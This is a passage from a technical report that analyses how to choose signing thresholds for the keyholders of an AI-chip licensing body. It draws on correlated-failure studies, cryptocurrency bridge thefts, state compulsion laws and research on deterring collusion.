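Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested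 that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, so hard inputs would play the role that bad months play in the beta-binomial model.

Critics, chiefly the N-version programming pioneer Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, said the result came from poor method. In their view, Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process, tested too little and chosen too small a problem, and a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own six-program experiment, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

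Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the six-program study had counted identical faults, but the important question is whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. They found no sign that the critics had tested independence. Their own programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had also reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, using 20 other programs. That group reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that the benefit of redundancy depends on how independently design faults show up as failures.

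The objection about scale is stronger. All these experiments used small programs, mostly written by students, and Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other applications. Redundancy still helped. A majority vote among three of their programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

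Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They used five coding tools, 23 AI models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the failures came from two closely related conditions in the specification, where programs by several different tools used the wrong circle to enclose three points. Using different programming languages did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which a correlation could be calculated, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

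Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of all possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387. Voting easily masks a single bad program, but not a mistake that most of the trio share, and the worst trios failed 419 times. This suggests that a threshold of keyholders protects well against one careless institution but poorly against a weakness that several share.

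More testing can't fully settle whether keyholders fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. A licensing body that wants fewer than one wrongful license per million faces a similar problem.

### The effective number of keyholders

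A convenient way to express dependence is to ask how many fully independent keyholders would be equivalent to the actual ones. If n keyholders have an average correlation of ρ, the standard formula is:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n−1) × ρ)

Nine keyholders with a correlation of 0.25 therefore count as 9/3, or three, independent keyholders. The formula comes from the variance of the fraction of keyholders that fail, which measures how much that fraction fluctuates over time. For independent keyholders the variance is p(1−p)/n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n−1)ρ, which gives the same variance as n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent keyholders.

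Under the formula, adding similar keyholders also has diminishing value. At a correlation of 0.25, going from nine keyholders to 20 raises the effective number only from 3 to 3.5, and it can never exceed four (1/ρ). At a correlation of 0.1, seven keyholders have an effective number of 4.4, and the limit is ten.

The effective number describes ordinary variation in how many keyholders fail, but a licensing body cares about rare events in which many fail together. If nine keyholders follow the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.25 and p at 2 percent, their effective number is three, but a 5-of-9 rule has a 0.71 percent chance of a wrongful license. That is about six times the 0.12 percent chance for three independent keyholders with the same p and a 2-of-3 rule.

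Two bodies with the same effective number can also have very different risks. Suppose one seven-member body has four keyholders who always fail together and three independent ones, while another has two trios, each of which always fails together, and one independent keyholder. In both, six of the 21 pairs are perfectly correlated, so the average correlation is 0.29 and the effective number is 2.6. With a 4-of-7 threshold and a p of 2 percent, the first body has a 2 percent chance of a wrongful license, because one event gives the attacker four keys. In the second, an attacker needs both trios, or one trio and the independent keyholder, so the chance is 0.12 percent.

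The effective number is therefore useful as a warning that a large body may have fewer independent keyholders than its size suggests. To choose m, the body has to know which keyholders fail together and, most importantly, the size of the largest such group.

### Shared absence

War, sanctions and network outages can make several keyholders unavailable at once. The pandemic did this to the volunteers who guard the internet's root key. The same models apply, with q replacing p and the size of the blocking group replacing the threshold.

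Suppose that 1 percent of the time, sanctions bar one country's keyholders from dealing with the licensing body. The chance of a blocked license then depends on how many keyholders that country has:

| Keyholders in the group | Blocked licenses per million at 4-of-7 | Blocked licenses per million at 5-of-7 |
|---|---|---|
| No group | 194 | 3,757 |
| 2 | 418 | 5,982 |
| 3 | 2,047 | 13,719 |
| 4 | 10,192 | 13,719 |

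A group of three can block every license at 5-of-7, so the higher threshold that protects against their government's orders also makes the sanctions more disruptive. If the beta factor were 10 percent, meaning that 10 percent of absences came from causes that take out all seven keyholders, such as a worldwide outage of the network they use to sign, licenses would be blocked at least 0.5 percent of the time at any threshold.

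Shared absences also tend to last a long time. Sanctions that block every license for one year per century and scattered outages that block every license for one week in a hundred both stop licensing 1 percent of the time, but the full year probably does far more harm than 52 separate weeks. The expected-loss formula treats them as equal unless the body raises the assumed harm of a blocked license to account for long stoppages.

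If three keyholders face both a 1 percent risk of secret orders and a separate 1 percent risk of sanctions, the best simple threshold is still 5-of-7, with an expected loss of 0.016. A chip that can identify these three keyholders' signatures can do better by requiring four signatures and counting at most two from the three. A government that controls all three then needs two outsiders to issue a wrongful license, just as it would at 5-of-7. But if sanctions remove all three, the four outsiders can still issue licenses. The expected loss falls to about 0.005.

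## Checking whether keyholders are really independent

The best threshold depends on which keyholders fail together, and their names alone do not show this. Seven institutions may rent servers from the same company or rely on the same engineer to run their systems. A licensing body can audit its keyholders for such links. Cryptocurrency custodians also use m-of-n rules, and past thefts from them show which links have mattered in practice.

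### The dependency audit

The audit has four steps:

1. For each keyholder, record the countries that can give it legal orders, its funder, the employer of the people who sign, its hardware and software vendors, its cloud host, the administrator of its systems, how it would recover a lost key, and where it gets the information it uses to judge requests.
2. Wherever two or more keyholders share an entry, describe an event that would affect all of them, such as a court order or a flaw in a product.
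3. Count the signatures the event would give an attacker, and the signatures it would take away from the body.
4. Compare the first count with m and the second with n−m+1. If either count reaches its limit, that one event is enough to cause a wrongful or blocked license.

Suppose the seven-member body uses 4-of-7 and audits its keyholders, A to G. It might find these links:

| Event | Keyholders affected | Signatures an attacker gains | Signatures the body loses |
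|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 secretly orders its keyholders to sign | A, B, C | 3 | 0 |
| Hackers exploit a flaw in vendor X's signing device | A, B, D | 3 | 0 |
| A cloud company suspends its customers' accounts | A, B, D, E | 0 | 4 |
| A thief copies the backup keys at one storage firm | C, D, E, F | 4 | 0 |
| Someone falsifies the registry of chip owners | All seven | 7 | 0 |

Any one of the last three events is enough on its own. Two of them are easy to fix by moving E to another cloud host and F's backup to another firm. The registry is harder to fix because the keyholders need some common record of who owns which chips.

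Pairs of events matter too. An order from country 1 and a flaw in vendor X's device would together give an attacker keyholders A, B, C and D. If each were in effect 1 percent of the time, independently of the other, the chance of both at once would be 100 in a million, about 19 times the chance of a wrongful license at 4-of-7 with independent keyholders.

### Keys that one company or person controlled

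Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity. Its bridge, which moves money between blockchains, paid out when five of nine validators signed. Sky Mavis, the game's maker, ran four of the nine. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis had too many users to handle, a separate organization called Axie DAO let it sign some transactions for a fifth validator. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody revoked the permission, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022).

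Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) recounts that in March 2022, hackers used targeted phishing to compromise one Sky Mavis employee, and from there reached the four validators and the forgotten permission. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-pegged coins, together worth about $600 million. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw funds.

Ronin named the small number of validators as the root cause of its breach and planned to have more than 100 eventually. More validators would have helped only if Sky Mavis did not control most of the new ones. An audit would have needed to look for old permissions as well as current contracts.

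Some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network, so Ronin had set the threshold at five to avoid blocked payments. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, which meant that any two absent validators could stop every payment.

Multichain, another bridge, nominally had a much larger group of signers. In *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment*, Lavi_54 and dabar_90 described 21 servers that each held part of the key. Signing required 11 of them. Multichain said that various organizations and individuals ran the servers, though many of these operators were members of its own team.

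In May 2023, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home. The team then learned that all the servers ran under his personal cloud account and that nobody else could log in, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). One person therefore controlled a system that was supposed to require 11 of 21 keyholders.

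Both kinds of failure followed. The team could not operate the servers, and in July someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. That figure comes from the Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), which relied mainly on the claimant's account because Multichain did not take part. Days later, about $107 million more left. The team said Zhaojun's sister had moved it to keep it safe, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*.

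A questionnaire might not have revealed the problem. According to the claimant, Multichain's terms of use promised that no single person could control the servers. A licensing body should therefore test what its keyholders report. It could suspend one administrator's access on an announced day and see which keyholders stop signing.

In June 2022, an attacker stole $100 million from Harmony's bridge after stealing two of its five keys, which were enough to sign. According to Halborn's *Explained*, Harmony had protected each key with a passphrase and a key management service, and no machine could read more than one decrypted key. SecurityWeek's *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind $100 Million Horizon Bridge Heist* reported that the FBI blamed North Korea's Lazarus group, but the public accounts do not identify a weakness that both keys shared.

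Harmony's 2-of-5 threshold may explain the loss even if the keys had no shared weakness. If each key independently had a 2 percent chance of being compromised at any given time, an attacker would control at least two of the five for about one week every five years. Harmony later moved to 4-of-5.

### Honest keyholders and false requests

In all three cases, the attacker or insider controlled enough keys or servers to authorize payments. An attacker can also deceive the people or machines that use the keys, without controlling the keys. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost $1.5 billion this way in February 2025. Finance.ua's *Самые громкие криптовзломы последних лет* describes how hackers broke into an outside developer's workstation and inserted code that made the transfers look legitimate while sending the money to themselves. The three signers who approved the transaction were honest,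 but they had all relied on the same display.

The difference determines whether a higher threshold helps. If attackers have to steal keys, each additional required signature means another key to steal. If every keyholder sees the same false request, each one signs it as readily as a real one. If each keyholder is absent 5 percent of the time (q = 0.05), a false request would get enough signatures 99.98 percent of the time at 4-of-7. At 7-of-7 it would still succeed 70 percent of the time, failing only when someone was absent. In the scoring method used earlier, a signature then adds ln(0.95/0.95), or zero, because it is equally likely on a real request and a false one.

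Shared software can cause the same problem even when no one is looking at a screen. Liquid is a network for moving bitcoin between exchanges, and 11 of its 15 keyholders must sign to release the reserves. In September 2026 attackers withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin ($320 million), roughly 95 percent of the reserves, according to The Straits Times' *Bitcoin network says $405 million stolen in latest crypto hack* (2026). Exactly 11 valid signatures authorized the payment, according to Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network*.

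Nobody had stolen a key. Preliminary analysis suggests that a bug in the node software let the attackers create tokens with no bitcoin behind them, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Liquid Network-Hack* (2026). The keyholders' servers checked that the payout address was authorized, but not that bitcoin backed the tokens. A developer had written a fix a month earlier, but the released version did not include it. The attackers, who said they meant to protect the money, returned 3,400 bitcoin after the network fixed the bug, according to TechRadar's *Liquid Network halts new transactions*.

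Mempool.space, a member of the same federation, ran a service that rejected the block containing the withdrawal. The service run by Blockstream, the company behind Liquid, accepted it. The payment needed signatures from 11 of 15 keyholders, so five keyholders with Mempool.space's check could have stopped it by refusing to sign.

The largest theft of 2026 involved an automated signing system. Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion in October, and its early investigation found no leaked private key, according to The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026). Its wallets on ten blockchains used different types of keys and signatures, but all of them signed for the attacker within about half an hour. The analytics firm TRM Labs said the most likely explanation was that the attacker could make Binance's signing system approve any transaction, according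 to International Business Times' *Binance Hack Explained*. Binance first pointed to one engineer's laptop and then reported other points of entry, so the cause was still uncertain in the days after the theft.

Different keys therefore gave little protection when one system decided what they would all sign. A licensing body's keyholders would also have to sign by machine, and if all seven hired the same company to do this, they would have the same weakness as Binance.

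A license request in Petrie's design is essentially a random number, so keyholders need an outside record to tell a hospital's chips from a smuggler's. At 4-of-7, at least four keyholders would have to check requests against a record that an attacker could not falsify along with the shared registry. If only three did, an attacker who falsified the registry could still get a license from the other four. Each extra record can be wrong or offline, which raises q. Making requests anonymous to protect rivals would remove the details that keyholders need to check.

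### How large a group can safely be

The audit's limits give a simple cap on group size. Let g be the number of keyholders in one group, such as those with the same government or vendor. The group must stay below both limits, m and n−m+1, so g can be at most m−1 and at most n−m. The cap is the smaller of these two numbers:

| Threshold | Largest group that cannot issue a license alone | Largest group that cannot block one alone | Cap | Fewest groups for seven keyholders |
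|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6-of-7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

With a 4-of-7 threshold, any four keyholders could approve a harmful license or block a legitimate one, so no government or vendor should have more than three keyholders. With 5-of-7, three keyholders could block a license, so the cap falls to two and the body would need keyholders from at least four countries and four vendors.

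Staying within the cap is a minimum requirement. Ronin met it on paper, since the cap for 5-of-9 is four and Sky Mavis ran four validators. But an attacker who controls a group at the cap needs only one more key. In the shock model with a 1 percent chance of secret orders, the expected loss at 4-of-7 is 0.078 if three keyholders are under the same government and 0.0046 if two are, so moving one keyholder to another country cuts the loss 17-fold.

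The cap also does not account for the loss ratio. For a group of three, 5-of-7 came out best in the shock model at a ratio of 100, even though its cap is two. At a ratio of 1, 4-of-7 would come out best. If the body cannot reduce the group to two, it has to decide which risk to accept.

### Requiring signatures from every region

A chip that can tell whose signature it is checking could also enforce a two-level rule, which sets one threshold within each group and another across groups. For example, it could require two signatures from each of three regions. Seven keyholders don't divide evenly into three regions, so suppose the body has nine, three in each region. As before, p is 2 percent, q is 5 percent and the loss ratio is 100. Each region's government also has a 1 percent chance, independently of the others, of secretly controlling all three of its keyholders.

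To obtain a wrongful license under the two-level rule, an attacker must control at least two of the three keys in every region:

1. Without a government order, the chance of controlling at least two of three keys is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.118 percent.
2. With the possibility of an order, the chance for one region is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00118, or 1.12 percent.
3. For all three regions it is 0.0112³, or about 1.4 in a million.

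For a legitimate license, each region has a 0.725 percent chance that two or more of its keyholders are absent. The chance that this happens in at least one region is 1 − 0.99275³, or 2.16 percent.

| Rule for nine keyholders | Wrongful licenses per million | Blocked licenses per million | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six | 303 | 643 | 0.031 |
| Any seven | 19 | 8,361 | 0.010 |
| Two from each region | 1.4 | 21,593 | 0.022 |
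| Any six, with at least one from each region | 23 | 918 | 0.003 |

A two-level rule that requires two signatures from each region makes a wrongful license over 200 times rarer than a flat rule that accepts any six, although both need six signatures. Under the flat rule, two governments with active orders have enough keys between them. But the two-level rule also blocks about 34 times as many licenses, because two absences in the same region can stop one. A flat 7-of-9 rule has less than half the expected loss of the two-level rule.

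The best rule in the table combines the two ideas by accepting any six signatures that include at least one from every region. Two governments acting together still need a key from the third region, but two absences in one region no longer prevent approval.

Both regional rules give each region a veto. If sanctions also had a 1 percent chance of removing each region's keyholders, the combined rule would block about 3 percent of licenses. Its expected loss would rise to 0.033, still below the 0.039 of the best flat threshold. Regional quotas cannot prevent harm from a vendor that supplies all three regions, so the body would have to apply the cap to vendors separately.

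### Using several vendors

btcguide's *Picking Your M and N*, a guide to storing bitcoin, advises owners not to let any one vendor's devices make up a quorum. It gives the example of a 2-of-4 rule with three vendors, one of which supplies two devices. If that vendor has a serious flaw, an attacker could spend all the money, so 2-of-4 needs four vendors. The guide adds that few good devices are available, and owners with five keys will almost certainly have to use some vendors twice. Under 3-of-5 this is acceptable, because the cap is two.

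More vendors also mean more products that might have a flaw. Suppose that each product has a 0.5 percent chance of having a flaw that attackers can currently use to get signatures, on top of each keyholder's separate 2 percent risk. For a 4-of-7 rule:

| Vendors | Chance that at least one product has such a flaw | Wrongful licenses per million |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor for all seven keyholders | 0.5% | 5,005 |
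| Three vendors, supplying three, two and two | 1.5% | 502 |
| Seven vendors | 3.4% | 13 |

Using three vendors instead of one triples the chance of a flaw somewhere but makes a wrongful license about ten times rarer. The body is better off with three vendors unless each of their products is nearly six times as likely to have a flaw as the single vendor's. The benefit depends on the threshold. At 1-of-7, one flawed product is enough to produce a wrongful license, so using seven vendors raises the risk from 13.6 to 16.2 percent.

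The vendors' products also have to differ internally. Verichains, a security firm, found flaws in open-source threshold-signature software that affected several vendors, and estimated that at least $8 billion was at risk. An audit that records only the brand of each signing device would miss this shared code, so audits should also list the software libraries in each device.

A software flaw can let one keyholder act alone, as probably happened at THORChain, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies. *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026) reports that one of THORChain's more than 100 validators drained about $10.7 million in May 2026, although no validator is supposed to be able to move funds alone. The validator most likely joined with a specially crafted key and recovered the full signing key by watching which signing sessions succeeded or failed. Fixes for this type of attack had existed for nearly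 three years, but THORChain ran an old copy of the software without them. A researcher reproduced parts of the attack but cautioned that this does not prove the thief used it.

If such a flaw affected a licensing body, an attacker would need to compromise only one keyholder. With p at 2 percent, the chance of controlling at least one of seven keyholders is 13 percent, compared with about five in a million for controlling four. Billions of signatures a day would also give an attacker many signing sessions to observe.

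One argument against a threshold signature scheme is that all keyholders would have to follow the same protocol, so a flaw in its design could expose them all, whoever wrote their software. If the chip instead stored seven public keys and counted valid signatures, each keyholder could use different software, and breaking one key would reveal nothing about the others. This design would need a more complex circuit, and the list of keyholders would be harder to change.

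Diversity can also work within a single keyholder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build a security processor for the same chip, which would lock down if the processors' outputs did not match. Neither bloc could exploit a backdoor in its own processor, because the other bloc's processor would block it. The part that compares the outputs would need protection that both blocs trust. A keyholder could similarly require matching outputs from two signing devices. If each device had a 0.5 percent chance of a usable flaw, the chance that both had one would be 0.0025 percent, assuming the flaws were independent. But if each was out of service 1 percent of the time, the keyholder would be unable to sign about 2 percent of the time.

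### Laws that can compel a signature or silence

A government whose laws let it give keyholders orders does not need to hack or bribe them. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities order someone to disclose the key to encrypted data. The order can also require secrecy, and anyone who then reveals it can go to prison for up to five years.

The Act exempts keys intended only for electronic signatures, as long as nobody has used them for anything else. A British keyholder could lose this protection by using its licensing key for encryption, so it should never do so.

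The exemption covers only disclosure under that Act, and a government that can order a keyholder to sign doesn't need the key. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British ministers can give telecommunications operators secret notices requiring steps the ministers consider necessary for national security. A judicial commissioner must approve each notice. An institution that signs licenses online would need its lawyers to determine whether it could receive one. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader, and requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep it secret.

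The audit should therefore check who can give each keyholder orders, since they may be outside the country where its office is. A keyholder can be subject to the laws of the country where its parent company, its staff or its servers are. If keyholder D in the example is in country 2 but belongs to a company in country 1, both governments may be able to pressure it. Country 1 could then pressure A, B, C and D, which is enough keyholders to issue a wrongful license at 4-of-7.

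The body also cannot rely on keyholders' promises to report orders that the law forbids them to disclose, so it would have to look for other signs. If each keyholder's signing hardware numbered every signature, as Aarne and Petrie propose for states that approve rules, a secret license would leave a gap in the published sequence. The other keyholders could see the gap without anyone breaking the law.

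## Collusion and bribery among keyholders

A licensing body could pass every check in the audit and still issue a wrongful license if four unconnected keyholders agreed to sell one. The formulas for independent failures do not cover this case, because a briber starts with the keyholders who will accept the smallest bribes and can continue until four agree.

*Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) makes the same criticism of threshold cryptography in general. Designers usually assume that an attacker controls too few participants to meet the threshold and that everyone else follows the rules. But an attacker who is one participant short has a strong motive to corrupt one more.

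Keyholders may collude without being bribed. If four of the seven are governments with large AI industries, each might want a secret license for its own clusters, and they could sign one another's licenses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote on the rules, and a company that buys many chips would want them to be lenient.

### The price of the cheapest coalition

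The body can estimate the cost of corrupting each keyholder rather than how often corruption happens. A keyholder's price is the smallest payment for which it would sign a wrongful license. A keyholder with a 30 percent chance of getting caught and a $100 million penalty would want at least $30 million, plus more to overcome any moral reluctance. If it also gained $30 million from the license itself, it might sign for very little. Buying a wrongful license costs the sum of the m lowest prices.

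Suppose the seven keyholders have prices of $20, $30, $40, $50, $60, $70 and $80 million. At 4-of-7, the cheapest four cost $140 million. If the body adds two keyholders who would each sign for $5 million and leaves m at four, the cheapest four cost only $60 million. The table shows what happens at higher thresholds, assuming for now that a keyholder charges the same to refuse a legitimate license as to sign a wrongful one:

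| Rule | Cost of a wrongful license | Cost of blocking all licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7, before the additions | $140 million | $140 million |
| 4-of-9 | $60 million | $150 million |
| 5-of-9 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 6-of-9 | $150 million | $60 million |

No threshold for the larger body matches the original on both costs. If each of the two new keyholders cost $80 million to bribe instead, 5-of-9 would raise both costs to $200 million. If m stays fixed, however, adding even an incorruptible keyholder can't raise the cost of a wrongful license, because the attacker can bribe the same four as before.

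These sums assume that an attacker must pay separately for each key. If one person controls three keys, as happened in some of the cryptocurrency thefts, the attacker pays only once. The body should therefore count the price of bribing each decision-maker once, however many keys that person controls.

### Colluding to refuse

To stop all licenses, an attacker has to buy n−m+1 refusals. Refusing is probably much cheaper than signing, because a wrongful signature is lasting evidence while a refusal has many innocent explanations. The keyholder can say that its network was down or that its lawyers needed another week. If a refusal costs a fifth as much as a wrongful signature, the costs for the original seven keyholders are:

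| Threshold | Cost of a wrongful license | Cost of blocking all licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | $90 million | $40 million |
| 4-of-7 | $140 million | $28 million |
| 5-of-7 | $200 million | $18 million |
| 6-of-7 | $270 million | $10 million |
| 7-of-7 | $350 million | $4 million |

Suppose a wrongful license is worth up to $100 million to an attacker, and a stoppage is worth up to $15 million to a rival of the licensed companies. Under 3-of-7, the attacker could bribe three keyholders to approve a license for less than the license is worth. Under 6-of-7, the rival could bribe two keyholders to withhold approval for less than the stoppage is worth. Ruling out both leaves 4-of-7 and 5-of-7.

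Yakira and colleagues propose to make refusal expensive by taking a deposit from each participant and destroying all the deposits if too few cooperate. In their example, a lottery takes in 1 million in ticket sales, and 250 participants deposit 10,000 each. Any 226 of them can produce the random number that picks the winner. Blocking the draw takes 25 refusals, so it costs the refusers 250,000 in lost deposits. They conclude that colluding to learn the winning number early is irrational unless one entity holds at least 113 seats, which would require deposits of 1.13 million. The high threshold makes blocking the cheaper attack, even with a penalty for refusing.

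Under this rule, innocent keyholders in a small licensing body would often lose their deposits. At 5-of-7, ordinary absences alone would make everyone forfeit their deposits about once every five years.

### States that vote as a bloc

Aarne and Petrie consider giving some states more votes than others. A state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but Aarne and Petrie expect states to have an incentive to make their representatives vote together, which could leave far fewer independent judgments than votes.

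Suppose state X has three votes, state Y has two, and states Z and W have one each. At 4-of-7, X needs the agreement of only one other state. Without X, the other three must all agree. Y's second vote gives it no more power than Z or W, because all three can help form a majority in exactly the same cases. If an attacker has a 2 percent chance of controlling each state's decision, independently of the others, the chance of a wrongful license is about 0.12 percent. That is more than 200 times the chance with seven independent keyholders.

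Requiring a minimum number of states to sign, as well as a minimum number of votes, would limit this. The body could require four votes from at least three states, but then any two states could block every license, even Z and W, which have only two votes between them. Alliances raise the same problem among states with one vote each, so the body should count allies that usually vote together as one bloc when it applies its cap on group size.

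### Seeing who signed

Punishing collusion requires knowing who took part. Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* distinguishes two existing kinds of threshold signature. In an accountable scheme, anyone can tell from a signature which t participants made it, and no group can frame another. In a private scheme, the signature reveals neither the signers nor the threshold. In the paper's example, a bank requires three of five executives to approve a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, an accountable signature identifies the three who signed.

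The simplest accountable scheme is a list of ordinary signatures, one from each signer. A chip that stores seven public keys and counts valid signatures uses this scheme. If the chip instead checks one combined signature from a private scheme, an inspector who finds a wrongful license cannot tell who signed it.

Boneh and Komlo propose a third scheme, called TAPS. The signers encrypt the accountable signature and attach a proof that the encrypted signature is valid. The public can check the proof without learning who signed, while a holder of a secret tracing key can decrypt the signature and identify the signers. Several parties could share the tracing key so that none of them can use it alone. The signature must encode the whole signing group, so it needs at least n bits, which is not a problem for seven keyholders. The chip would need more complex cryptography.

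Private signatures make it easier for a keyholder to quietly disobey a government that has ordered it to refuse a rival's licenses. An accountable signature would let that government check whether the keyholder obeyed. Even with private signatures, a government with access to the keyholder's office could check in other ways.

Full tracing identifies the key that produced a signature, but not whether its holder was bribed or hacked. A bribed keyholder can claim that hackers used its key, and some keyholders who make this claim will be telling the truth. The body can suspend the key in either case, but a serious penalty for every traced signature would also punish victims of hacking.

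Refusals are harder to trace, since a license with five signatures does not show whether the other two keyholders refused or were never asked. The body could require every keyholder to publish a signed answer to each request, with a reason for any refusal, and then look for patterns. If three given keyholders each missed 5 percent of weeks independently, all three would miss the same week about once in 154 years. Two such weeks in a year would justify an investigation, though a shared network outage could also explain them.

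### Public logs

If the rules require keyholders to record every license in a public log, any license missing from the log is evidence of wrongdoing. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies services of this kind, in which a group of servers answers requests and records them publicly. The servers might sell a client unrecorded answers, but in many such services the client then has proof of the breach and could report it.

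Someone has to find the missing license and be willing to show it. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar weakness in services where a group of agents holds encrypted messages until some condition is met. If enough agents collude, they can unlock a message early without being detected. A wrongful license in a hidden data center could also go undetected, because the data center's owner has good reason to keep quiet.

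A chip could refuse any license that lacks a signed receipt from the log. Some web browsers already apply a similar rule to the certificates that identify websites. But a chip with no outside connection can't check that the log operator published the entry, so the operator could collude with keyholders by issuing false receipts. The operator is then effectively one more keyholder whose signature every license needs, and an outage at the log would block all licensing. Requiring receipts from any two of three logs would reduce the risks of both collusion and outages.

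### Deposits and rewards for informers

Yakira and colleagues also use deposits to turn colluders against one another. Anyone who submits proof of collusion receives a reward, and every other participant loses their deposit, including honest ones, because the proof cannot identify the colluders. Each colluder then has a reason to report the collusion before someone else does.

The deposits have to be large when there are few keyholders. Yakira and colleagues require successful collusion to be worth less than (m−2)/2 deposits, in this report's notation. In their lottery, where m is 226, each participant can deposit 1 percent of the money at stake. At 4-of-7, the limit is one deposit, so if collusion were worth $1 billion, each of the seven keyholders would have to deposit more than $1 billion.

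Colluders can also write their own contracts. Kelkar and colleagues describe a retaliation contract, in which the colluders pay deposits that they lose if anyone reports them. If the informer is anonymous, the contract can destroy everyone's deposit. They prove that a large enough deposit defeats any reward scheme, even one that keeps informers anonymous and identifies every colluder.

Their more encouraging result is that retaliation can be made expensive. In their scheme, a sole informer receives nearly all the deposits, but nobody gets a reward if two or more people report. The official deposit has to cover each colluder's gain. Every dollar beyond that raises the retaliation deposit each colluder needs by about t−1 dollars, where t is the number of colluders. With 1,000 colluders, an extra $1,000 each forces them to put up about $1 million more each. With four colluders, the increase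 is only $3,000 each, so a licensing body of seven gets little benefit.

Rewards for informers protect against collusion only if the colluders' threats are limited. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) summarizes the finding that this protection is impossible if retaliation can impose unlimited penalties and feasible otherwise. A criminal contract can only take money that someone has deposited, but a government can threaten its own keyholder's staff with prison. Rewards for informers are therefore better suited to deterring bribery by companies than collusion by states.

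Kelkar and colleagues find one exception to their impossibility result. If the servers offer a permanent service, they can leave their deposits in place indefinitely. A client who buys a secret answer could wait until its retaliation deposit is returned and then report the servers. To prevent this, the servers would have to keep the client's money forever, which a one-time client would probably refuse. But the owner of a large cluster may want secret licenses every week for years, so it may accept this condition.

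The penalty needed to deter collusion also depends on what the colluders sell. According to *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026), a coalition is deterred exactly when its expected loss is at least the present value of everything the buyer can do with the leak. If a leak stays useful forever and is worth v in every period, and a payment one period later is worth a fraction δ of the same payment now, the expected loss must be at least v/(1−δ).

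Suppose a wrongful weekly license is worth $1 million. If the colluders sign for only one week, an expected penalty of $1 million is enough to deter them, because Petrie's random numbers prevent reuse. If they sell copies of their keys instead, and the weekly discount factor δ is 0.998 (about a 10 percent annual discount), the expected penalty has to be $500 million. Tamper-resistant hardware that keeps keyholders from copying their keys therefore makes bribery easier to deter, even though they can still misuse the keys.

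### Tracing keys that keyholders sell

Threshold keys often rely on secret sharing, which splits one secret key into n shares so that any t of them can reconstruct it. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) considers servers that offer their shares for sale when there are still too few sellers to reconstruct the key. Its schemes make it possible to prove which servers leaked their shares. A licensing body could pose as a buyer and catch corrupt keyholders before a real attacker had bribed enough of them. But if a keyholder sells signatures and keeps its share, there is no leaked share to trace.

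Dziembowski and colleagues introduced a related idea, secret sharing with snitching, in 2024. If colluders illegally reconstruct the secret, at least one participant gets a proof that it happened, even if the colluders use cryptographic methods to compute jointly without showing one another their shares. According to an IACR summary (2025), the guarantee holds only if no large coalition exists whose members trust one another. Four agencies of one government would break that condition, and four close allies might.

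The technique also fits licensing poorly. Kelkar and colleagues use it for a long-term storage wallet, and note that the group cannot sign a payment without some member learning the whole key. This property is useful when any signature before the agreed time is suspicious, but keyholders who sign licenses all day would routinely expose the whole key to a member.

### Secret keyholders and rotation

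Keeping keyholders' identities secret makes it harder for an attacker to approach them with a bribe, but it doesn't stop a corrupt keyholder from looking for a buyer. The licensing body also has to know who the keyholders are to audit them for shared owners and vendors, and states are unlikely to trust anonymous institutions with their chips. Hiding the schedule of who signs when may be more realistic than hiding the full list of keyholders.

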